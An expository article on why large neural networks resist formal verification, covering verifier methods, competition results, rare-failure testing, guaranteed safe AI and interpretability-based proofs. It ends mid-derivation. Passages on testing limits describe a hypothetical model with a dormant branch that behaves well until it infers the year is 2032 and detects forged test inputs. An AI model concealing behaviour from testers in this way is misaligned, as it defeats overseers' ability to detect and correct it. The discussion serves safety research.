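# Why large neural networks resist formal proof, and why heuristic arguments are sought instead

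## What a proof about a neural network would have to show

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. An automatic training process adjusts the weights until the program does well on examples, so nobody writes down the rules the finished network follows. Testing shows only how the network behaves on the inputs someone tried. Formal verification aims to prove, by reasoning a machine can check, that the network has a stated property, for instance that no slight change to a certain photograph will alter its label. Engineers have widely succeeded in verifying conventionally designed systems. Verifying neural networks remains an open problem, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verification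 programs.

Some researchers have concluded that proof is the wrong goal for the largest networks. Most of the work in this direction comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems from acting against their makers' intentions. Its researchers look for heuristic arguments, which are deductions from the weights that yield a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Whether an estimate is a good substitute depends on what a proof would guarantee.

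### A network as a fixed function

Once training ends, the weights stay put and the network is a mathematical function like any other. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write the simplest common design, the multilayer perceptron, as

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\big(W^{(L)}\cdots\,\phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi(W^{(1)}x)\big)\cdots\big)$$

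Here $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each $W$ is a table of weights that multiplies the list it receives, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Many networks also add a constant at each layer. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each number separately. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without $\phi$, the tables would multiply out into a single table, and the network could represent only straight-line relationships.

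A network small enough to do by hand has one input number and two hidden units, with weights 1 and −1, whose results it adds up:

$$M(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$$

Neither term can be negative, so the output is never negative. This argument is already a proof about a neural network, and it establishes the result for infinitely many inputs from the weights, without running the network.

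A transformer, the design behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. It has layers like those above, plus attention layers, which use the tokens to compute how much each position should draw on the others.

A chatbot can be treated as a fixed function even though it usually picks the next token partly at random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, remove the randomness by always taking the token with the highest score. One can instead count the random bits as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation*.

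### Local, average and universal properties

A property is a precise statement about a network's behaviour. Verification researchers usually write it as a condition on the input and a condition on the output, as in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026). They then ask whether every input that meets the first condition leads to an output that meets the second.

The property that this field studies most is local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$, and let $M_i(x)$ be the network's score for label $i$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if

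$$M_{y_0}(x) > M_i(x)\quad\text{for all } i\neq y_0 \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The last condition means that no pixel differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses the same region. The region contains a vast number of images, but they are all near-copies of one photograph, so a different photograph would need its own proof.

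An average property concerns performance over a whole distribution of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, state it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l,M(t))\big]\ \ge\ b$$

where $t$ is an input, $l$ the right answer, $D$ the distribution that produces them and $f$ a scoring rule. If $f$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the statement is that accuracy is at least $b$. Mistakes are compatible with it, however grave, so long as $D$ makes them rare enough.

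For the most dangerous outputs one would like a universal property. Let $C(y)=1$ if the output $y$ is of a forbidden kind, and $C(y)=0$ otherwise. Then the claim is

$$C(M(x))=0\quad\text{for every possible input } x$$

Claiming that a model $M$ never fails on any input is different from claiming that its failure rate, $p=\Pr_{x\sim D}[C(M(x))=1]$, is low. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, draw this distinction for software in general: standard verification checks whether any input causes a failure, while reliability estimation estimates the probability of drawing such an input. A single counterexample refutes the universal claim but gives no information about the rate. A proof of the universal claim shows that the rate is zero under every input distribution.

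All of this assumes that someone can state the property formally, but there is no agreed formal definition $C$ for a property like "never deceives its user". Hilton concedes that solving the mathematical problem of computing a catastrophe's probability would still leave open how to define a catastrophe.

### Bounds, and the two extreme proofs

A proof about an average usually gives a bound, a number that the true value cannot fall below. In the scheme of Gross and colleagues, the proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that, for any network of a given design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the record of running that calculation on a particular network. The result is the bound $b$, and since the theorem is short, the length of the proof is roughly the length of the run. They measure tightness as $b$ divided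 by the true accuracy, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. A bound that excludes nothing is called vacuous.

Bounds also matter for local robustness, although the question there is yes or no. Verification programs often compute a lower limit on the margin by which the correct label outscores every other label. If that limit is above zero, the property holds. If the smallest true margin is 0.3 and the computed limit is −0.5, the limit is correct and the network is robust, but the program has failed to prove it. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, and complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. A verifier can therefore be sound no matter how often it answers "don't know".

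A proof must also account for rounding if it is to apply to the network as it runs on a computer. Many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues had to tighten their contest's rules because an apparent counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid or invalid depending on how a machine carries out the arithmetic.

Two proofs about accuracy are always available in principle for a network with finitely many inputs. The first runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy. The second notes that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no work. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and checking them all takes an estimated $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. That is feasible, but each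 additional number in the sequence multiplies the number of inputs by 64. The small language models in Wu and Hilton's experiments have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so ten tokens of text already allow about $7\times10^{46}$ inputs.

A useful proof about a large network must therefore be far shorter than the exhaustive check and give a far tighter bound than the vacuous proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that no such proof is realistic for complex behaviour in large networks, because a proof must allow for every way the parts might interact.

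### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

Besides proving things about a network, one can run it on randomly drawn inputs and average the results (sampling), or deduce an estimate from its weights (a heuristic argument).

| | What it assumes | What it can conclude | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The formal description matches the running network | The property holds, or a bound holds with certainty | The proof is too long, or the bound vacuous |
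| Sampling | Test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that matters | An average, with a margin of error at a chosen confidence | Rare events; changed inputs |
| Heuristic argument | Quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation | A best estimate, open to revision | Structure that everyone overlooked |

The two-unit network from earlier shows what "open to revision" means. If the input is as often positive as negative, each hidden unit is active half the time. Treating the units as unrelated, one would estimate that both are active on a quarter of inputs. If one then notices that their weights have opposite signs, the estimate drops to zero. A proof never needs such revision. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) observes that a proof must rule out every other correlation or coincidence, while a heuristic estimate has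 to account only for those noticed so far.

An example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, with specific numbers added here, shows how much sampling, proof and heuristic estimation can differ. A network reads 20 bits and outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a crude look at the weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on 100 of its 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. The sampling estimate of the average is 1. The runs prove only that the average lies between about −0.9998 and 1. The heuristic estimate is 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001. It counts the 100 known outputs as 1 and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because nobody has found a reason why they should resemble the known ones.

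If the hundred inputs were random, the sampling estimate is clearly more reliable. The heuristic estimate becomes as good only when someone supplies the reason for the constant output. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believe a short reason exists, but they have not proved it. They deliberately accept this disadvantage because their working rule, given in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, is never to assume that unseen behaviour looks like seen behaviour. A network might behave well on everything that resembles a test and badly elsewhere.

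Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions together, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and the weights show that the conditions are independent. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances, and multiplying them gives $10^{-18}$. The Alignment Research Center estimates that reaching the same figure by counting disasters directly would take around $10^{18}$ runs. The shortcut depends on the conditions being independent. If they had a common cause, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

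### Why clean tests say little about rare failures

Sampling measures accuracy very well, but it is poor at measuring failures that almost never happen. When the failure rate is well below one in $N$, a test of $N$ runs nearly always finds no failures, and as Wu and Hilton note, the result is then the same whether the rate is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

What a clean test does establish follows from a short calculation. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of $N$ clean runs is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance has sunk to 5%:

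$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all has a failure rate of at most 0.57%, or one in 174, at 95% confidence. A model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

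Ray and Thakkar calculate that bringing the limit down to one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a billion would be expected to fail three times in that many runs, and would have only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 74% chance, its true failure rate must be ten times lower than the target.

The runs must also be independent, and test prompts often are not, because their writers produce many of them from the same templates. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's approximate correction gives an effective sample size of 29% of the nominal one, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

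Failure rates this small matter because, at a billion requests a day, a one-in-a-billion failure happens about once a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, warn that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. They extrapolated from the queries that came closest to producing such behaviour, and could forecast it for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes rates from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ as too low to estimate by plain sampling.

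Combining logical checks with testing can reduce the number of tests needed. In one of Ray and Thakkar's examples, a single logical check settles the program's behaviour on all but 0.57% of the input probability. If testers can draw inputs directly from the unsettled part, guaranteeing a failure probability below one in a billion would take about 17 million failure-free runs instead of three billion. This works only where logic can settle most of the input space, and it is unclear whether it can do so for large networks.

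The limit of $3/N$ holds only for the distribution that supplied the tests, so running more tests does not address a change in the inputs. All the failures might occur on inputs that are very rare in that distribution but very common in the new one. In that case, as Kaur shows, passing every test places no limit on the new failure rate. If no input became more than $K$ times likelier, the limit would be $3K/N$, but no such $K$ can be assumed when people search for a failing input and submit it on purpose. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers from its input that the year is 2032. Testers can forge newspapers with later dates, but a capable model may detect the inconsistencies, and testing it on more unconvincing forgeries would reveal nothing further.

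A heuristic estimate of a failure rate is also tied to a stated distribution. Hilton hopes that this distribution can be broad and only needs to contain a convincing forgery somewhere, because the estimate would detect the dormant branch in the weights without anyone having to find the input that triggers it. A universal proof would cover every input and so would not depend on the choice of distribution, but nobody knows how to produce one for a large network.

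## How formal verification works on networks and where it stops

Verification programs routinely prove claims about how a small network behaves on every input in a limited region. This works because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, one for active neurons (those with a positive input) and one for inactive neurons. Fixing which neurons are active makes the whole network a linear function, and standard algorithms quickly find the maximum and minimum of a linear function over a region with flat sides.

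### Splitting neurons into cases

The most direct method goes through every combination of states. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has up to $2^n$ of them, and a program that checks each one has covered every input. Take the network

$$f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+1)-\text{ReLU}(x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

Since $x+1$ is never negative here, the left neuron is always active. Only the right one needs a split, at $x=0$:

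$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } -1\le x\le 0\\ (x+1)-x=1 & \text{if } 0\le x\le 1\end{cases}$$

The output therefore ranges over exactly $[0,1]$.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied case splitting to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ combinations of cases. The program avoided nearly all of them by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It gives each neuron one variable for its value before the ReLU and another for its value after, and lets the two temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs the violations one at a time and splits a neuron into cases only when repairs are not enough. Katz and colleagues proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft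 is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

A much cheaper method gives up exactness. Interval arithmetic records only the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, and passes these limits from layer to layer at roughly the cost of running the network twice. In the example, the left neuron lies in $[0,2]$ and the right one in $[0,1]$, so their difference lies in

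$$[0-1,\;2-0]=[-1,2]$$

The result is correct but three times as wide as the true range. The network could output −1 only if the left neuron output 0, which requires $x=-1$, while the right neuron output 1, which requires $x=1$. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons receive the same $x$.

Splitting at $x=0$ alone does not fix this. For $x$ between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic still gives $[1,2]-[0,1]=[0,2]$, although the function is constant there. The case analysis above gave the exact answer because it kept $x$ as a symbol, and it cancelled.

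Linear relaxation keeps the symbol without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ can lie anywhere between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, then

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

For the right neuron, $l=-1$ and $u=1$. Substituting the two lines into $f$ gives

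$$\frac{x+1}{2}\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;1+(1-\alpha)x$$

The left side is never below 0, and with $\alpha=1$ the right side is 1, so the relaxation gives the exact range without splitting. Setting the slope $\alpha$ to 0 would have given an upper limit of 2. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, therefore tunes these slopes by gradient ascent, much as one trains a network.

The exact answer was possible because only one neuron was in doubt. Moving the two bends apart spoils it:

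$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12)-\text{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

This function also ranges over $[0,1]$, but the best possible slopes give bounds of $[-0.125,\,1.125]$. The excess arises because the relaxation allows the left neuron to output 1.125 at $x=\tfrac12$, where its real output is 1.

### Branch-and-bound

Suppose we want to prove that $g$ never exceeds 1.1. The relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.125, so the verifier can only return "don't know". Branch-and-bound then splits the right neuron into two cases, inactive and active, and computes new bounds for each. If the right neuron is inactive, $g(x)$ is just $\text{ReLU}(x+\tfrac12)$ with $x\le\tfrac12$, which is at most 1. If it is active, the left neuron is active too, and $g(x)=1$. Both cases stay below 1.1, which completes the proof.

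On a larger network, the verifier discards every part it has settled and keeps splitting the rest. It stops when no part remains, which completes the proof, when it finds a counterexample, or when it runs out of time. Good bounds settle large parts early, so the verifier avoids checking most of the $2^n$ cases. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools of 2026 all combine linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes a recent addition to α,β-CROWN that uses linear constraints to shrink the region still to be searched.

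### Two early results on the limits

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. An algorithm that did would also quickly solve many other problems for which no fast method is known.

The reason is that a network can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one is given clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" and asked whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron

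$$\text{ReLU}\big(1-a-(1-b)-c\big)$$

outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds, so the sum of all such neurons is zero exactly when every clause holds. Two more neurons per variable, combined as $\text{ReLU}(a)-\text{ReLU}(2a-1)$, give zero only when $a$ is 0 or 1 and so exclude fractional values. Proving that this network's sum never reaches zero on permitted inputs amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

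A counterexample is always short, since it is a single input. Most computer scientists believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no comparably short proof that they are unsolvable. If they are right, the result also means that some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of manageable length. This applies to the worst networks one could construct, and it does not show that trained networks are among them. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all within the time limit.

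Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found a more practical limit in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Fast verifiers at the time relaxed each neuron separately and then took further shortcuts. To test whether the shortcuts caused the weak results, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 processor-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for a range of image classifiers. This barely narrowed the gap between the robustness they could certify and the robustness that seemed possible based on attacks on the same networks. The weakness came from the relaxation itself, as it did with the value of 1.125 in the example.

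Later methods got past this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter description of a single neuron that accounts for its individual inputs. Its fast algorithm beat the best result possible for any method limited by the barrier. Branch-and-bound tightens the relaxation by splitting the problem into cases, and α,β-CROWN also adds constraints that tighten it further. The ACAS Xu networks show the combined effect. Ladner and colleagues recall that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 checks within 116 seconds each, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

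### What verifiers could do in 2026

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 sets. α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers had an AI coding agent write over two months, finished close behind.

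The following results of α,β-CROWN, from the report by Ladner and colleagues, give an idea of the range:

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules for avoiding collisions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Local robustness | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
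| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition. Its perfect score may make it look easier to verify than it is, because the 18 properties range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image, and a single-pixel change leaves the states of far fewer neurons uncertain. The scores for the TinyImageNet classifier and the transformers make those networks look harder to verify than they are, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets of problems, had removed images that a simple method could already verify. The number of parameters is thus a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many neurons could be in either state across the input region and how loose the bounds become between input and output.

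Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification, but this reduces its accuracy. One classifier trained this way labels 84% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66% as both correct and robust when each pixel may change by up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. A version trained for changes of 8/255 is 57% accurate, with 35% certified. Even for such networks, the verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 problems undecided after 1,000 seconds each. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results showing that every robust network can be closely approximated by one that interval arithmetic can prove robust, but the approximating network probably has to be exponentially large.

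Verifiers also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner received one, on problems that its own developers had designed with hidden counterexamples. A verifier's answer is only as reliable as its code, unless the verifier also produces a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

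### Transformers and language models

Transformers are harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) traces the difficulty to attention, which multiplies and divides quantities that all depend on the uncertain input. In a plain ReLU network, each layer multiplies its input only by fixed weights.

The simplest case is a product $qk$ in which both numbers lie between −1 and 1. A verifier can enclose it under a flat plane:

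$$qk\;\le\;q-k+1$$

At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, the product is −1, but the plane $q-k+1$ gives an upper bound of 3. The mirror-image plane, $k-q+1$, is exact at that corner but has the same error at the opposite corner, $q=-1$ and $k=1$. A single attention head that processes 100 tokens, each represented by 64 numbers, computes 640,000 such products before the softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one.

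In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two planes and tune the mixture for each product. They tested the method on ten models that classify the sentiment of a review, including TinyBERT, a small language model with four layers. On six-layer transformers it could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could, but the average time per problem on one set of reviews rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. In every problem only one word changes, by a small shift in the list of numbers that represents it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region covered by such shifts may contain few real words.

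In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) improve one step of this calculation. Given separate limits on each of $K$ attention scores, they find the exact worst case for a weighted sum of the softmax outputs by checking only $K+1$ candidates instead of $2^K$. They also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from those limits alone. On a small model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03, the method certified 78% of correctly classified images, compared with 20% for a standard verifier. When the allowed change was 0.05, it certified 26%. With all ten digits, it certified only 1.2% even at 0.03. Part of the remaining loss comes from the separate limits, which discard how the scores vary together.

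Formal verification has been applied to parts of real language models, but not to a whole one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined the simpler stand-in networks that researchers use to read a model's internal state as a short list of meaningful features. They proved limits on how far a stand-in can deviate from the original when words are replaced by synonyms, for individual layers of models including GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters. At an early layer of GPT-2, the certified error was typically below 1 in every coordinate, and the model's own state shifts by about that much under the same replacements.

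They had to construct each layer's set of possible states from samples, because sets propagated from the input often become too wide to be useful. They propose to link the layers by showing that everything one layer can output falls within the set assumed for the next, but at layer 6 of GPT-2 the assumed set is still about five times too small. A more basic obstacle is that replacing a single word with a synonym changes GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21% of their tests. The model is therefore not robust to synonyms in general, and better verifiers would only find the counterexamples faster.

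The leading AI companies do not publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, an openly available model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is about 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer in the competition.

### Randomized smoothing

One can certify much larger classifiers without looking at their weights if certainty is not essential. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version of this approach in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their method runs any classifier on many copies of an image, each with random noise added. The most common label is the output of a new, smoothed classifier.

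A small shift of the image can change the vote only slightly, because the clouds of noisy images before and after the shift largely overlap. If the winning label has at least probability $p>\tfrac12$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no shift shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Length here is ordinary Euclidean distance across all pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula is a theorem and holds whatever the classifier computes. Only $p$ is uncertain, since one estimates it by sampling. That sampling does not suffer from the doubts about test distributions discussed earlier, because the tester generates the noise.

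If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.99993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius $R$ is about $3.8\sigma$. Ten times as many copies would raise $R$ only to about $4.3\sigma$. More noise also increases $R$, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly classified within a radius of 0.5. That distance, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a typical input image, changes each value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. Each guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and covers only the neighbourhood of one image. The idea is awkward to extend to language because one cannot add a little Gaussian noise to a word. One can delete or mask words at random instead, but Ladner and Althoff note that certified defences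 against adversarial prompts scale poorly.

### The specification problem

A verifier, however fast, can only check a property that someone can state formally. The rules for ACAS Xu were easy to formalise because the network's five inputs are physical quantities, such as speeds and angles, and its outputs are five possible advisories. The rule "Never report clear of conflict when the other aircraft is close and on a collision course" translates directly into inequalities. Local robustness avoids defining what a picture shows by assuming that one picture's label is right and that near-copies share it.

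No comparable formula exists for a harmful output. Whether a text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Instructions for handling a toxic chemical may protect one reader and help another poison someone, and a dangerous plan can be spread over several answers that are each harmless on their own. A formula that refers only to the text cannot distinguish these cases.

One substitute is to train a second network to recognise harmful text, then prove that the first network never produces anything the second would flag. The proof would inherit every mistake of the second network and would have to cover both networks at once.

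The safeNLP problems, described by Ladner and colleagues, show what formal properties about language currently look like. One of the two tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers rephrased each question in many ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The property to be proved is that a small classifier, with about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, verifiers proved 418 of 1,080 such properties and refuted 662. A proof does not cover questions whose wording falls outside the box, or the language model that produced the numbers. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence.

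### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a response to these difficulties. Its 17 authors include Clark Barrett, who also worked on Reluplex, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under the proposal, the developers of a powerful AI system would supply a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier would then have to show that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee need not be absolute and may instead limit the probability of harm.

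This rightly locates harm in a text's consequences rather than in the text itself, but the world model then has to predict those consequences. Andrew Dickson challenges this step in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. For the threats that people worry about most, he expects no adequate model in the near future. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen, for instance, would require predicting how arbitrary molecules affect a human body. It is also impossible to measure the initial state of such systems completely. Dickson does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to matter.

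Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the approach accept that every guarantee is relative to a model. Engineers already certify aircraft and bridges on that basis, using conservative models and safety margins. The reply is convincing for power grids or industrial controls, whose behaviour engineers understand well, but much weaker for a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, because nobody has a model of what those people will do with the answers.

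Another reply is that we can verify a network's output instead of the network itself. Dalrymple's programme at the British research agency ARIA pursues a version of this idea, in which an AI system submits a plan or control policy with a proof that it is safe, and a gatekeeper accepts it only if the proof is valid. A small, trusted program can check the proof, so the size of the network that found it no longer matters. The same approach works for software. *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* (2025) proposes that language models write both the program and the proof, so that people need to review only the specification. At the time, simply asking a model for such proofs produced none that passed the check, but AI systems have since become far better at writing them.

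Developers can also verify the conventional code around a model. Mathematicians and engineers have verified demanding programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of C took about 20 person-years to prove correct. Code verified to that standard could guarantee that a model never sends a message or runs a command without approval. Ladner and colleagues also mention using a small verified network to screen the inputs to a larger one.

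These approaches work best when what is being checked has a precise meaning, as a program or a circuit design does. They offer little for ordinary conversation, where the output is prose and the specification problem still applies in full. An approval step guarantees that someone sees a request, but not that the person recognises a harmful one. Neither the gatekeeper nor the surrounding code examines the weights, so neither can reveal whether a model that behaves well today contains a branch that will activate in 2032.

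## Shorter proofs from knowing how a network works

The verifiers described above apply the same general method to every network. Someone who understands how a particular network arrives at its answers can write a much shorter proof about it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to gain this understanding by studying a network's weights to recover the algorithm that training produced. Gross and colleagues tested whether such knowledge leads to proofs of accuracy that are far shorter than a check of every input.

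Gross and colleagues deliberately chose an easy test case. They trained 151 transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has a single attention layer, no ReLU neurons and about 8,300 weights. Each started from a different random initialization and was trained on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their accuracy over all inputs averaged 99.92%. Gross and colleagues then ran 102 proof strategies on every network.

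### The algorithm inside the network

Call the four numbers $t_1,\dots,t_4$. Leaving aside some small terms that depend on the order of the numbers, the network gives a candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\text{logit}(c)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}\alpha_i\,V(t_i,c)+U(t_4,c),\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{A(t_4,t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{A(t_4,t_j)}}$$

Here $A$, $V$ and $U$ are 64-by-64 tables obtained by multiplying the network's weight matrices. $A$ determines the share of attention $\alpha_i$ that each of the four numbers receives, and these shares add up to one. $V$ contains the effect of an attended number on each candidate's score. $U$ adds a direct effect of the last number, because the network produces its answer at that position.

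Gross and colleagues found that the rows of $A$ are almost identical, so attention hardly depends on the last number. Along each row, the entries rise by about 1.24 from one number to the next, so each number gets about $e^{1.24}\approx3.5$ times as much attention as the number one smaller. On the input 12, 50, 7, 46, the 50 gets more than 99% of the attention.

In nearly every row of $V$, the largest entry is on the diagonal. It exceeds the others by about 22 points on average, so an attended number mainly raises its own score. This fails for numbers up to about 6, but only around 0.01% of inputs consist entirely of such numbers. The entries of $U$ and the terms that depend on order are small. In short, the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it.

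### Pessimal ablation

This description is only approximately true, so it proves nothing yet. Interpretability researchers usually test such a description by ablation, replacing whatever it leaves out with zeros or averages and measuring whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of order on attention, for example, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The network evidently does not need that part, but a proof has to show that the part does no harm while it is there.

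Gross and colleagues therefore use what they call pessimal ablation, which sets everything the explanation leaves out to its most harmful possible value. If the network still answers correctly with those values, it must also answer correctly with the real ones.

Suppose copying gives 50 a lead of 20 points over 49, and the direct table $U$ never favours 49 over 50 by more than 5 points. The lead is then at least 15 points for every possible last number. Once we know the worst case in $U$, a single subtraction replaces a separate check for each last number, but the bound is looser. If $U$ favours 50 by 5 points for some last number, the true lead there is 25 points, which is 10 more than the proof guarantees.

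### Why three distinct numbers are enough

One of the 102 strategies is the exhaustive check, which needs the most computation. The cubic proof, as Gross and colleagues call it, needs the next most and examines only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. These are the largest number, the last number and one other that fills the remaining places.

To see why this suffices, take the input 5, 20, 50, 30, where the correct answer is 50, and consider the wrong answer 49. The network prefers 50 if its score is higher. Multiplying the difference between the two scores by the positive denominator that all the $\alpha_i$ share turns this condition into

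$$g(5)+g(20)+g(50)+g(30)>0$$

$$g(t)=e^{A(30,t)}\big[V(t,50)-V(t,49)+U(30,50)-U(30,49)\big]$$

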